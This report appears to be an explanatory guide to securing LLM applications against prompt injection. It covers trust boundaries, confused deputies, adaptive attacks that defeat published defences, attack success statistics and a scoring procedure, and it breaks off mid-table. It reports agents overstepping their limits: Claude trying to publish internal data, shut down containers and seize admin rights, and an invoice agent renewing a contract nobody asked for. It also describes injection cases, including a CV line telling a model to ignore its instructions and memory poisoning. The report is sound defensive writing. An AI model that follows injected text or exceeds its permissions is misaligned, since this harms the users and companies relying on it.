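# Trust boundaries for applications built on language models: limiting what a manipulated model can read, change and spend

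## LLM applications, prompt injection and trust boundaries

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes text and produces a continuation of it. An LLM application is ordinary software that collects text, passes it to such a model, and acts on the output. Examples include support desks, recruitment filters and email assistants. The security problem arises because the application may use a company's customer records, mail server or payment account when it acts on the output, while the text that steers the model can come from almost anyone.

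### From context window to tool call

The context window is all the text a model receives when it produces its next output. The application assembles this text again each time, usually starting with the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), followed by the conversation so far and any documents or records the application has fetched. A chat interface displays these as separate messages, but according to *Messages and Special Tokens*, a lesson in Hugging Face's course on building agents, the separation exists only in the interface. Software joins all the messages into one string, and the model, which keeps no memory of the conversation, processes the whole string again at every turn.

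A language model processes its input as a single sequence of tokens, which are short units of text, often a word or a piece of one. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that the markers showing where the system prompt stops and a user's message starts are tokens in this sequence. Descriptions of the model's tools are also in the sequence, because they go into the system message, according to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*.

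A tool call is a structured request by the model that ordinary software carries out. The model "never runs anything on its own", in the words of Anthropic's *How tool use works*, which documents the mechanism for developers who build on the company's Claude models. Suppose a shopper writes to a shop's assistant that a parcel never arrived:

1. The application sends the model the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the shopper's message.
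2. The model outputs a small block of structured data with the name of a tool, `look_up_order`, and an order number.
3. Application code reads the block, queries the order database with the application's own credentials, and appends the result to the conversation.
4. The application sends the lengthened conversation back to the model, which now outputs a second call, `issue_refund`.
5. Application code passes the refund to the payment provider, appends the confirmation and calls the model once more. This time the output is plain text, and the shopper sees it as the reply.

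The database query and the refund both run in the developer's code, so the developer can put a check in front of either. Some tools run on the model provider's servers instead. With Anthropic's web search, for example, the model may search several times before the application receives anything, and the developer's code cannot inspect each search beforehand.

The developer also decides how much of a request the model fills in. If a shopper has already picked an order from a menu, OpenAI advises developers to leave the order number out of the refund function's arguments and have the application supply it. OpenAI gives this advice to make calls more reliable, but it also improves security, because a manipulated model cannot substitute another customer's order number.

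Tool calls are either reads or writes. A read fetches data without changing it, as when the assistant looks up an order. A write changes stored state or sends something outside the application, such as issuing the refund or sending an email.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In the direct form, the attacker addresses the model, as when a visitor to a shop's website tells the chat assistant to forget its refund policy and pay out in full. In the indirect form, the instructions are in content that the model reads for someone else. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, David C describes a recruiter who has an LLM score job applications. One candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous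 instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The candidate can do this without access to the recruiter's system. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, points out in *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in its list of LLM risks, that such text can be invisible to people as long as it reaches the model.

People use the term "prompt injection" in wider and narrower senses. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, recalls that he coined it for the mixing of trusted and untrusted text in one context, and complains that many now take it to mean users tricking a chatbot into something embarrassing. The definition in OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) covers only instructions placed in external content, which leaves out direct injection by the user. OWASP's definition starts from the user's own prompt. The wider sense, which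 includes direct injection, is more useful for an application open to the public, because the user may well be the attacker.

Sorting a context window by trust runs into the same difficulty. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, a survey of 78 papers, class the system prompt and the user's prompt as trusted, tool results as untrusted, and retrieved documents as partly trusted. That classification suits a personal assistant whose only user owns the data, but not a public contact form, where the "user's prompt" comes from a stranger. It is safer to define low-trust content by who could have written it, as any text in the context window that someone other than the application's owner or the authorised user could have written. An incoming email is low-trust even in the authorised user's own mailbox, because anyone who knows the address could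 have sent it.

### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack on databases that developers have known about for nearly thirty years and now know how to prevent. SQL is the language in which programs query most databases. The weakness appears when a program builds a query by joining its own text to text from a user. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* uses the lookup of an account balance as its example. For a user called tom, such a program would produce something like this:

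`SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = 'tom'`

Now the user types `tom' or '1'='1` where the name should go. The joined text becomes:

`SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = 'tom' or '1'='1'`

The extra quotation mark closes the name early, and the text after it becomes part of the condition. Since '1' always equals '1', the condition holds for every row, and the database returns every customer's balance.

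A parameterised query prevents this. The developer writes the query with a placeholder, `WHERE user_name = ?`, and the program hands over the name separately. The order of events matters here, and PostgreSQL's *PREPARE*, a page from the manual of a widely used database, sets it out: the database parses the statement when the program prepares it, and substitutes the values only when the program executes it. By then the structure of the query is settled. A value can fill the slot that the developer left for it and can do nothing else, so the attacker's string becomes a strange user name that presumably matches no one. (The manual presents all this chiefly as a way to avoid parsing the same statement repeatedly.)

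A placeholder in a parameterised query can stand for a value but not for the name of a table or column, so OWASP recommends that code choose those names from a fixed list. Parameterised queries also don't check whether the person asking is entitled to the answer. As OWASP notes, an attacker can replace one legal value with another that the application may access but the attacker may not. Changing order number 1001 to 1002, for example, involves no injection. A tool in an LLM application can therefore use parameterised queries throughout and still fetch the wrong customer's order if the model supplies that order's number.

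Parameterised queries prevent data from being confused with instructions, and David C thinks this protection has no counterpart in an LLM. A database engine handles commands and values differently, so a placeholder can enforce the separation between them. He writes that under the hood of an LLM "there is only ever 'next token'", because the model performs a single operation, predicting the next token from the tokens so far.

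The markers between messages show where outside text begins and ends, but they can't serve as the missing placeholder because they only influence the model's prediction, as does every other token in the sequence, including the attacker's. The model has learned in training to treat text after a certain marker in a certain way, but no separate mechanism enforces this. Wang and colleagues call this a lack of privilege isolation: whatever the delimiters, the model processes the context as one sequence, and untrusted text can imitate trusted text.

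Developers can make attacks harder. David C lists work on detecting injected text, training models to prioritize their proper instructions, and marking more clearly which passages are data. He argues that all of these methods try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none. He concludes that it is "very possible" that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection the way developers can mitigate SQL injection. His argument is based on how current models work, so it does not rule out a future design that keeps instructions and data separate. That possibility makes little difference to anyone building on today's models, and researchers regularly report successful attacks on products in use.

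### The confused deputy

David C prefers an older comparison, the confused deputy, which is a program induced to use its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Its compiler, the program that turns source code into a runnable program, had permission to write in its own directory so that it could update a file of usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it to overwrite the billing information.

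Hardy attributes the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user who started it and the company that installed it. The compiler could not indicate which of them a given request relied on. His remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. To get debugging output, a user gives the compiler a capability for the output file. Users with no right to the billing file have no capability for it, so they cannot give the compiler one.

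MITRE's *CWE-441*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes the fault more generally as an intermediary passing on a request without preserving who originally made it. In one example, a component on a chip is not allowed to read certain protected registers, so it gets a second component that has access to copy out their contents. The fix is for the second component to forward the request under the first component's identity, so that the existing access control blocks it.

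Both repairs rely on a conventional program's ability to keep track of where a request came from. The compiler received the name of the debugging file from the user and the name of the statistics file from its developers, and the two stayed separate. When an LLM outputs a refund call after processing a complaint, however, the company's instructions, the complaint and the order record have all contributed to that output, and the call carries no record of which one was decisive. This is why David C calls an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy". Developers can repair a classical confused deputy, but he thinks they can only reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack on an LLM, and that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use of the technology.

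The two comparisons are closer than his post implies. MITRE remarks that most vulnerabilities involving an active attacker, including SQL injection, could be seen as confused deputy problems. The SQL injection analogy therefore describes the fault accurately, but it misleads when it encourages developers to wait for an equivalent of the parameterised query.

### A support assistant and its boundaries

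Consider an invented company that sells shop software to 400 merchants. Each merchant is a tenant, meaning one customer of a shared service, whose data must stay separate from that of the others. The company runs a support assistant built on an LLM:

- The assistant reads support tickets, and anyone can submit a ticket.
- It looks up orders through a single service account, an identity that belongs to the application and not to a user. This account sees the orders of every merchant.
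- It issues refunds, with no cap on the amount.
- It sends email to any address.
- Its system prompt contains an API key. The key is a secret, a value whose possession gives access.

Marking the trust boundaries helps show where the company could intervene. A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parts of a system with different levels of trust, and where software can enforce a check. For example, when a bank's server receives a transfer request from a customer's browser, it checks the login and balance itself, regardless of what the browser displayed.

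The assistant's first boundary lies between the public ticket form and the company's server. There, the server can limit a ticket's length or check whether the sender has logged in. It cannot reliably filter out instructions, because an attacker can reword them in endless ways, as David C says of blocking known phrases.

Once past the form, the ticket enters the context window, where it joins the company's instructions, the API key and any order records already fetched in one sequence with no boundaries between them. The order records can also contain low-trust content, since shoppers type their own names and delivery notes. A shopper at one merchant could therefore leave text that reaches the model weeks later, while it handles another person's ticket.

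The next boundary is where the model's output reaches application code. Every lookup, refund and email must cross it as a tool call in a fixed format. The company's code currently carries out any well-formed call, but it could first check each call against a set of rules or hold it for a member of staff to review.

The order database behind the application code has access control, but it receives only the identity of the service account, which is allowed to read everything. It will therefore return one merchant's orders while the assistant is working on another merchant's ticket. Nothing enforces the boundary between the 400 tenants, though the merchants probably assume that something does. Refunds go to the payment system with no limit on their size. Emails go to whatever address the tool call contains, including addresses outside the company, and the company cannot recall them.

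The assistant's permissions also violate least privilege, the principle that each part of a system should have only the access its task requires. In OWASP's example, a website's login page needs to read the table of user names and passwords but never write to it, while the sign-up page needs to add rows, so the two should use separate database accounts. OWASP acknowledges that developers grant too much access because it is easy and everything works.

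For LLMs, David C passes on a stricter version of the principle from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model that processes information from some party should have only that party's privileges while it does so. If a logged-in merchant sent a ticket, the model could access only that merchant's orders. If the sender were unknown, it could access almost nothing, even though the sender may be a shopper with a valid complaint about a lost parcel. If the company wants the assistant to help such people, it has to let the model take actions that the sender could not take directly, and check each one at a boundary outside the model.

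## Why designers assume the model can be fully manipulated

The company behind the support assistant could try to make the model harder to fool, or it could limit what the model is able to do once someone has fooled it. David C recommends putting more effort into the limits. Designers who follow this advice plan for a manipulated model, meaning one whose every output they assume an attacker chooses. This is a deliberately extreme assumption, and the argument for it has four steps:

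1. Models do not reliably separate instructions from data, so text in the context window can steer them.
2. Attackers adapt to the defence in front of them, so a defence that stops known attacks may not stop new ones.
3. Attempts are cheap and an attacker can repeat them, so a low success rate per attempt gives limited comfort.
4. A designer should therefore count every permission the model holds as one that an attacker may use.

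### Whether models can separate instructions from data

Language models process the whole context window as one sequence, and tests also suggest that they can't be relied on to separate instructions from data. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites tests by Zverev and colleagues in which current models failed to keep a usable separation between the two, and neither prompting nor further training reliably produced one.

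Narisetty and colleagues conclude only that defences inside the model offer no guarantee, and they accept that some of these defences keep the success rate of ordinary attacks low. The security writer Bruce Schneier goes further in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), saying that prevention is impossible in the general case, although developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases. A reader objected under the post that the paper Schneier relied on concerns jailbreaks, in which users persuade a model to break its own rules.

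The reader is probably right that "impossible" is too strong, but the argument needs only the absence of a guarantee.

### What happens when the attacker knows the defence

Developers often test a defence on a fixed set of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, instead tested twelve published defences with attacks tailored to each one. Most of these defences had originally been reported to hold attackers' success rates near zero.

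Their attacks repeat the same steps. The attacker proposes candidate texts, tries them on the defended model, scores how close each came to the goal, and uses the best ones to produce the next batch. One version used the model's internal parameters to calculate promising changes. In another, a second language model learned from the scores to write better attacks. A third was an evolutionary search in which a language model suggested the mutations. The team also held an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break defences by hand.

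| Type of defence | Defences tested | Result of the adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that mark trusted text, repeat the user's task or discourage harmful answers | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% success against each |
| Training the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, success in every case tested, and 96% |
| A separate detector that screens text | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% against the first three, 71% against PIGuard |
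| A hidden check that the attacker is not supposed to know | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel bypassed in every case; 76% to 95% against MELON |

Attacks had succeeded far less often in fixed tests. The standard attacks from a public benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign.

Knowing how a defence works can help an attacker beat it, as tests of MELON show. MELON runs the model twice, once normally and once with a harmless request to summarise what the tools returned. If the same tool call appears in both runs, MELON flags the tool results as containing an injection. When an attacker searched for injections without knowing this design, 76% of attacks succeeded. When the attacker knew the design, the search found injections that took effect only in the normal run, and the success rate rose to 95%.

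Nasr and colleagues allowed the attackers large amounts of computing power and fed the search the detectors' confidence scores, which a stranger filling in a ticket form would not see. Their success rates are for attackers who have already searched at length, so a rate of 95% does not mean that 95 of every 100 hostile emails would work. Two of the twelve defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, address jailbreaks, not prompt injection.

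These conditions weaken the study as a forecast of everyday attacks, but they matter much less for its main finding, that stopping known attacks is weak evidence that a defense will stop an attacker who adapts. On a subset of scenarios that both attempted, the automated search succeeded in 69% and the human participants, taken together, succeeded in all of them. Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are worth having because they stop some unsophisticated attacks.

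### How risk grows with repetition

In a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, 4.7% of the time after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. Gray Swan took the attacks from a contest among expert attackers and kept those that worked on several models. Anthropic charts the results in the model's system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model. The figures here come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

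If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − 0.047)^*n*, which is 38% for ten attempts and more than 99% for a hundred. The measured rate for a hundred attempts was 63.0%, so repetition helped the attacker a great deal, but less than the formula predicts. The attempts were therefore not independent, probably because some tasks were easy to attack while others withstood a hundred tries.

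The rates also depend on the kind of task. Narisetty and colleagues attribute the three figures to Gray Swan's coding tests, apparently by mistake. In the card's coding table, the rates for Opus 4.5 with extended thinking (a mode in which the model reasons at length before answering) are 0.3% after one attempt and 10.0% after 200.

Models have improved since. Anthropic retired the older benchmark because its models had almost stopped failing it. In the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports results from a newer benchmark with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. Attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases with one attempt and 2.0% within 15, down from 0.5% and 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Within 15 attempts, they succeeded 16.5% of the time against Muse Spark, the best model from another company, and 20.0% to 43.9% of the time against three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.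 A company can reduce its risk considerably by choosing a resistant model.

In a harder test on the same card, an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios, which it had already practised on against earlier models. Against Opus 5 with thinking switched on, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but the attacker succeeded at least once in 13 scenarios. If all the scenarios had been equally vulnerable, that many successes would have reached about 27 of them, so the successes were again concentrated in the weaker scenarios. Anthropic then added probes that inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. This reduced the success rate to 0.18%, but the attacker still succeeded in 4 scenarios.

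Anthropic calls these conditions deliberately permissive. Real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking, and repeated attempts increase the chance that someone notices. David C argues for monitoring on similar grounds, since an attacker will probably have to refine an attack and failed tool calls in the logs may reveal the early stages.

That reply only partly applies to the support assistant. Anyone can submit as many tickets as they like, and the assistant's answers give the sender some idea of what worked. If the 0.2% rate carried over to tickets, 500 hostile tickets would produce one success on average. An attacker also doesn't have to repeat an attempt against the same target. Anthropic warns that one text on a public web page can reach every agent that reads the page, and each company would then see only an attempt or two.

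Willison writes that in application security, "99% is a failing grade". He was responding to an article in *The Economist* that urged AI developers to imitate Victorian engineers, who allowed for unreliable iron by building in extra strength. Bad iron fails more or less at random, but Willison rejects the comparison for security because an attacker looks for the 1% of cases that fail.

### A test in which no attack succeeded

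The strongest evidence against the worst-case assumption came in August 2026 from a test of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Its auto mode adds probes that scan tool results for injected instructions, and a classifier that checks each tool call and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Trajectory Labs tested the product at Anthropic's request, running 72 indirect injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5.

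The attacks were strong enough to succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, 5.83% of the time with automatic review switched on and 19.03% of the time with full access. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports another test from Anthropic's system card in which no attacks succeeded, across 129 browser scenarios. If testers can't produce a single failure, it is reasonable to ask why anyone should design for a model under an attacker's complete control.

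Part of the reason is statistical. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that all 720 fail is (1 − *p*)^720, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.42%. The test therefore puts a 95% upper bound on the success rate of roughly 0.42% per attempt, or one in 240.

Ten runs of one scenario are unlikely to be independent, however, because the task stays the same and presumably the hidden text does too. If all ten runs of a scenario always turned out alike, the test would amount to only 72 observations. Dividing three by the number of observations, a common approximation when there are no successes, then gives an upper bound of about 4.2% of scenarios. The right bound lies somewhere between this one and the one for independent runs, and the clustering in Anthropic's coding tests is a reason to take the wider bound seriously. Combining the results for the three Claude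 models would not narrow it, because they faced the same 72 scenarios.

These are upper bounds, and the real rate could be zero, but a designer who wants to rely on the model has to consider the upper bound. At 0.42% per attempt, an attacker who made a thousand independent attempts would have about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 attempts without a success.

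A bigger problem than sample size is that both bounds apply only to attacks like those in the test, which were optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. The newer models had not seen these attacks, so the test fairly measures whether old attacks carry over, but not what an attacker could achieve by searching for attacks against Opus 5 and auto mode directly. Nasr and colleagues argue that testing can never prove a defence robust, and can at best show that someone tried hard to break it and failed.

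Anthropic reported in the system card for Opus 4.5 that no attack succeeded within 200 attempts when the model operated a computer with extended thinking, and said that it would develop stronger attacks. For the next version, Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reported that attacks in a graphical interface had a success rate of 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%. The stronger attacks probably explain much of the difference between the two versions, though the tests may have differed in other ways.

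It is also hard to tell how much auto mode contributed to the result, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even with permission checks switched off and no additional safeguards. A test of this size can't reliably detect a drop from 0.09% to zero, so the models themselves appear to account for most of the result. In a separate exercise, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, looked for weaknesses in the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic cautions that these attacks are more malicious than ordinary traffic, so 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in normal use.

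Willison wrote on 8 August that he would love to believe the result but wanted more independent confirmation. He described a software package whose ordinary-looking setup instructions lead the agent to install a second package, which then steals data. He could not see how any version of auto mode would prevent this. He also cited Anthropic's study of human reviewers, published alongside the evaluation, in which auto mode let through 11% of dangerous commands. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

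No independent repetition of the 720-attempt test appears to be public, but outside researchers have published attacks on the same product. Willison (2026) reported in late August that Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, got Claude Code with Opus 5 to run hostile code in auto mode. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* gives the success rates as three of five runs, three of five and four of five. These samples are tiny, and three successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Even 15% is far above the 0.42% bound, so the bound is a poor guide to kinds of attack that the test did not include. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes another attack, which uses text injected into a software library and works against both Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's automatic review.

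Willison later agreed with a reader that Rehberger's attack was not prompt injection in the usual sense, because the model never followed instructions from the attacker. The agent's surroundings misled it instead. The attack therefore does not directly refute Anthropic's claim about injection. The distinction matters less to the owner of the computer, because the attacker's code still ran on it.

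Anthropic writes that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. The August result is good evidence that copied or routine injections will rarely work on these products, but designers can't rely on it for a failure rate when one successful injection could empty an account.

### From a steerable model to the attacker's permissions

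The evidence shows that an attacker may sometimes steer a model. Designers go much further and assume that the attacker controls every output. They could make a weaker assumption, for instance that an attacker might trigger a refund but could never make the model combine a customer search with an email. They would then have to justify that limit, and the only available evidence would be more tests of the kind just described.

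It is simpler to assess the impact of an attack without predicting the model's behaviour. David C equates the impact of prompt injection with the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the application's tools. For the support assistant, designers would therefore ask which requests the refund tool would accept from an attacker, instead of whether a ticket could persuade the model to issue a large refund.

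The assumption also makes some claims provable. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) builds a mathematical model of an agent that follows a plan fixed before it reads any untrusted content. The attacker chooses which content the language model treats as an instruction and when the model obeys it. For some designs, Dongol can then prove that no choice by the attacker within the stated limits leaks more than the planned task would anyway. A benchmark can't establish this, because it covers only the attacks its creators thought to include. The proofs don't cover agents whose model chooses every tool call, such as the support assistant, or attacks that cause harmful actions without leaking data.

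Designers also make this assumption because companies replace their models often, and resistance to manipulation varies widely between models. Published figures are incomplete. In a mid-2026 comparison, VentureBeat found injection tests for four kinds of use in Anthropic's documents, for one in OpenAI's and for none in Google's. A company that relies on its model's resistance therefore has to reconsider its security every time it changes models, sometimes without any figures. A cap on refunds, by contrast, still applies when the model changes.

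Taken to the extreme, the assumption that an attacker controls the model would justify removing every tool. Dongol points out that a monitor that denies every call would satisfy his definition of security, so a designer must check separately that the agent can still do its job. A company can still grant permissions that an attacker might misuse. If the worst outcome is a wrongly labelled ticket, the company can accept that risk and rely on the model's resistance to manipulation to keep such errors rare. Uncapped refunds are too risky to treat this way, because even one successful attack could cost more than the assistant saves.

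The argument does not show that controls outside the model will hold. Narisetty and colleagues point out that rule-based defences have so far faced few adaptive attacks. These defences need testing too.

### Harm without an injected instruction

An attacker may be able to misuse an assistant without planting any text for the model to read. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that the firm Manifold Security found such a weakness in Claude for Chrome, an assistant that works inside the browser. Another browser extension could forge the click that starts one of the assistant's built-in tasks, and so make it read the user's email and documents. The weakness was in the software around the model, so even a model with perfect resistance to prompt injection would not have prevented the attack. A designer who assumes that an attacker already controls the model's outputs has allowed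 for this case without having to foresee it.

The assumption also covers a model that makes a mistake or exceeds its task without an attacker. In 2026 incidents that Anthropic describes from its own offices, Claude tried to publish an internal report on a public site after an upload failed, to shut down processes across about two thousand containers, and to gain full administrative control when its task required only read access to billing. Auto mode blocked all three attempts.

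A model that makes a mistake will usually do less harm than its permissions allow, while an attacker will aim for the worst they allow. If the support assistant misreads a complaint, it might refund a customer twice. An attacker who controlled it would repeatedly send the largest refund the payment system accepts. A limit strict enough for an attacker will therefore also contain most accidents, but a limit based on past accidents may be far too loose for an attack.

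## Scoring an application by the worst effect it could complete

To set limits strict enough for an attacker, the company behind the support assistant needs to know how much a manipulated model could refund, disclose or send before anyone or anything stopped it. That depends on the permissions and checks around the model, so the company can work it out on paper before an attack happens.

### Reach, blast radius and completed effect

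OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for heads of corporate security, offers three measures for scoring an agent by the worst effect it could complete. An agent here is a model that chooses its own tool calls.

- The reachable surface covers everything open to the agent: which data and systems it can get at, what it can do there, and where it can send things.
- The effective blast radius is the harm that remains possible once controls outside the model have taken effect.
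- The maximum completed effect is the most consequential outcome the agent can bring about before someone or something else has to make an independent decision.

OpenAI's example is an assistant that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Suppose it can open any customer's case, but staff must approve each reply before it is sent. Its reachable surface includes every case file and, through its drafts, every customer's inbox. Requiring approval leaves that surface unchanged but reduces the blast radius, because a fraudulent email now goes out only if the model is manipulated and a careless reviewer approves it. The maximum completed effect is smaller still. Without approval, the model can at most read confidential records and write falsehoods into a draft.

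This holds only if data can leave the application by email alone. OpenAI warns that approving the sending step does not undo the sensitive read or prevent disclosure by another permitted path. If the same assistant could fetch web pages, it could put a customer's details into the address it requests, and the website's owner would receive them without anyone approving a draft. The worst effect the assistant could complete would then be disclosing customer records, even though emails still needed approval.

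OpenAI doesn't say how to treat a reviewer who approves a bad draft. On the most natural reading, the resulting harm counts toward the blast radius but not toward the maximum completed effect, which covers only what happens before the reviewer decides. The maximum completed effect can therefore look reassuringly small even if the reviewer approves everything.

A second model's approval does not count as an independent decision under this measure if that model reads the hostile ticket, because the same text may manipulate it too. OpenAI separates enforced controls, such as a policy that blocks unapproved destinations, from advisory checks, such as a second model that reviews an action and recommends escalation. It advises against relying on advisory checks alone when an effect must never happen automatically.

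David C's test, which imagines an attacker with direct access to the application's tools, gives much the same answer in one step. A tester can carry it out by removing the model, calling each tool from a script and noting which calls succeed. A refund above $50 will succeed if only the system prompt forbids it, but not if the refund code enforces the limit. Read literally, though, the test misses anything the model can disclose without a tool. For example, the support assistant's API key is in its system prompt, and a manipulated model could print it in a reply.

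### Functionality, permissions and autonomy

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines excessive agency as the weakness that allows damaging actions in response to a model's unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output, whatever caused the model to malfunction. This weakness can give an application a large maximum completed effect, and OWASP traces it to three root causes.

Excessive functionality means the tools can do things the application does not need. In one of OWASP's examples, a developer wants an assistant to read documents and installs a third-party extension that can also change and delete them. In another, a team tries a tool during development and switches to a better one, but the old tool remains available to the model.

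A tool has excessive permissions when the account it uses on another system can do more than the tool needs. For example, a tool that only needs to read from a database may connect with an account that can also insert, update and delete rows. A tool meant to open one user's documents may log in with an account that can open everyone's.

An application has excessive autonomy if it takes high-impact actions without an independent check. For example, an extension might delete a user's documents without asking the user to confirm.

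OWASP shows how the causes combine with the example of a personal assistant that summarises incoming email using an extension that can also send messages. A malicious email gets the model to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. Any one of three changes would have prevented this: an extension that cannot send, a login that grants read-only access, or a rule that the user must press "send" on every message. The first two have the same effect initially, but the read-only login is sturdier because the mail server will still reject outgoing messages if a developer later installs an extension that can send them.

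Functionality and permissions determine what the model can reach, and autonomy determines how far it can go before it needs approval. The support assistant has too much of all three. Its email tool accepts any address, its service account reads every merchant's orders, and nobody checks its refunds.

OWASP lists logging and rate limits separately because they don't prevent excessive agency but can reduce the damage. Rate limits do this directly, but logging helps only if someone reads the logs and responds in time.

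Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in the 2026 edition of OWASP's list, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. In OWASP's announcement (2026), Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity says this is the risk for which expert judgement most clearly matches the record of real incidents. Zenity supports the project and has a commercial interest in the subject, but the edition draws on thousands of incidents.

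### Permissions granted and uses intended

A score should cover everything the permissions allow, including uses that nobody intended. In an example from OpenAI's guide that involves no attacker, an agent that processes invoices notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that it can keep working. The vendor and the amount may both be permitted, so each component lets the payment through. But a renewal commits the company to a contract, and nobody asked the agent to make one.

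To include the renewal in its assessment, the company needed to describe the agent by what it could do, "can pay any permitted vendor up to the limit", rather than by its intended use, "pays approved invoices". A model can depart from the intended use by mistake, and an attacker has even less reason to keep to it.

OpenAI concludes that a credential or a tool connection does not authorise every action it makes possible. That is right as policy, but a company scoring an application has to count every action the connection makes possible, authorised or not, unless a control blocks it.

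### A scoring procedure

These ideas can be turned into a procedure with five steps:

1. List every read, write, destination and lasting store within the model's permissions, along with anything confidential in the system prompt. A lasting store is a place where someone can leave text now that a model will read later, such as a customer record or the agent's own memory.
2. Mark the reads that can bring in low-trust content, and trace each path from that content to an effect.
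3. Follow each path to the first independent decision, whether a person makes it or code that the model cannot influence. Note what has already happened by then.
4. Record how many people the effect touches, how much money is at stake, whether the company could reverse it and how soon anyone would notice.
5. Give each path a level, and let the worst path set the level for the whole application.

The level depends on whether the company could reverse or absorb the whole effect at a cost it has agreed to in advance and, if not, whether an enforced control confines the effect.

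| Level | Can the company reverse or absorb the effect? | Does a control confine it? |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Yes | Not needed |
| Serious | No | Yes, to one tenant or to a sum the company could survive losing |
| Critical | No | No |

Most of the steps come from OpenAI's guide, which tells companies to ask what an agent can access or change and which outcomes are irreversible, costly, regulated or hard to detect. It also tells them to trace low-trust input to a consequential effect and identify the independent boundary that limits it. This report adds the separate entry for lasting stores, the count of people affected, the three levels and the rule about the worst path. Nobody has validated the procedure as a whole, and a hospital would probably want stricter levels than a shop.

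A control may end a path for only some requests. With a $50 cap in the refund code, a $500 refund is blocked, but a $40 refund continues to the payment system. If the attacker can repeat the $40 refund, the effect to record is the total refunded.

The sooner someone detects a harmful effect, the fewer times it can be repeated. Suppose the payment system accepts ten $80 refunds an hour. If someone notices after an hour, the loss is $800. If nobody looks for the 60 hours between Friday evening and Monday morning, it is $48,000. An effect that nobody would ever notice should count as irreversible, since nobody would try to reverse it.

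Stores that persist between sessions need their own entry because the text in them may do harm long after it arrives. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a hostile document retrieved in a routine search can corrupt an agent's long-term memory and influence an unrelated session weeks later. In MINJA, an attack the survey covers, attackers who could only send queries planted entries in an agent's memory with a 98.2% success rate. A designer who looks at one conversation at a time would see only a note saved to a record and would probably rate it harmless. In the support assistant, the delivery notes that shoppers type are a store of this kind.

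An application gets the level of its worst path because an attacker can choose which path to use. If 19 paths lead to wrongly labelled tickets and one leads to uncapped refunds, the average level will be low, but the attacker will use the refund path. However, a company can repair several critical paths and see no change in the overall level, so it should also record the level of each path to show progress.

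### The support assistant's first score

Applied to the support assistant as the company first built it, the procedure gives the following result.

| Part of the application | Worst path before an independent decision | People and money | Reversal and detection | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
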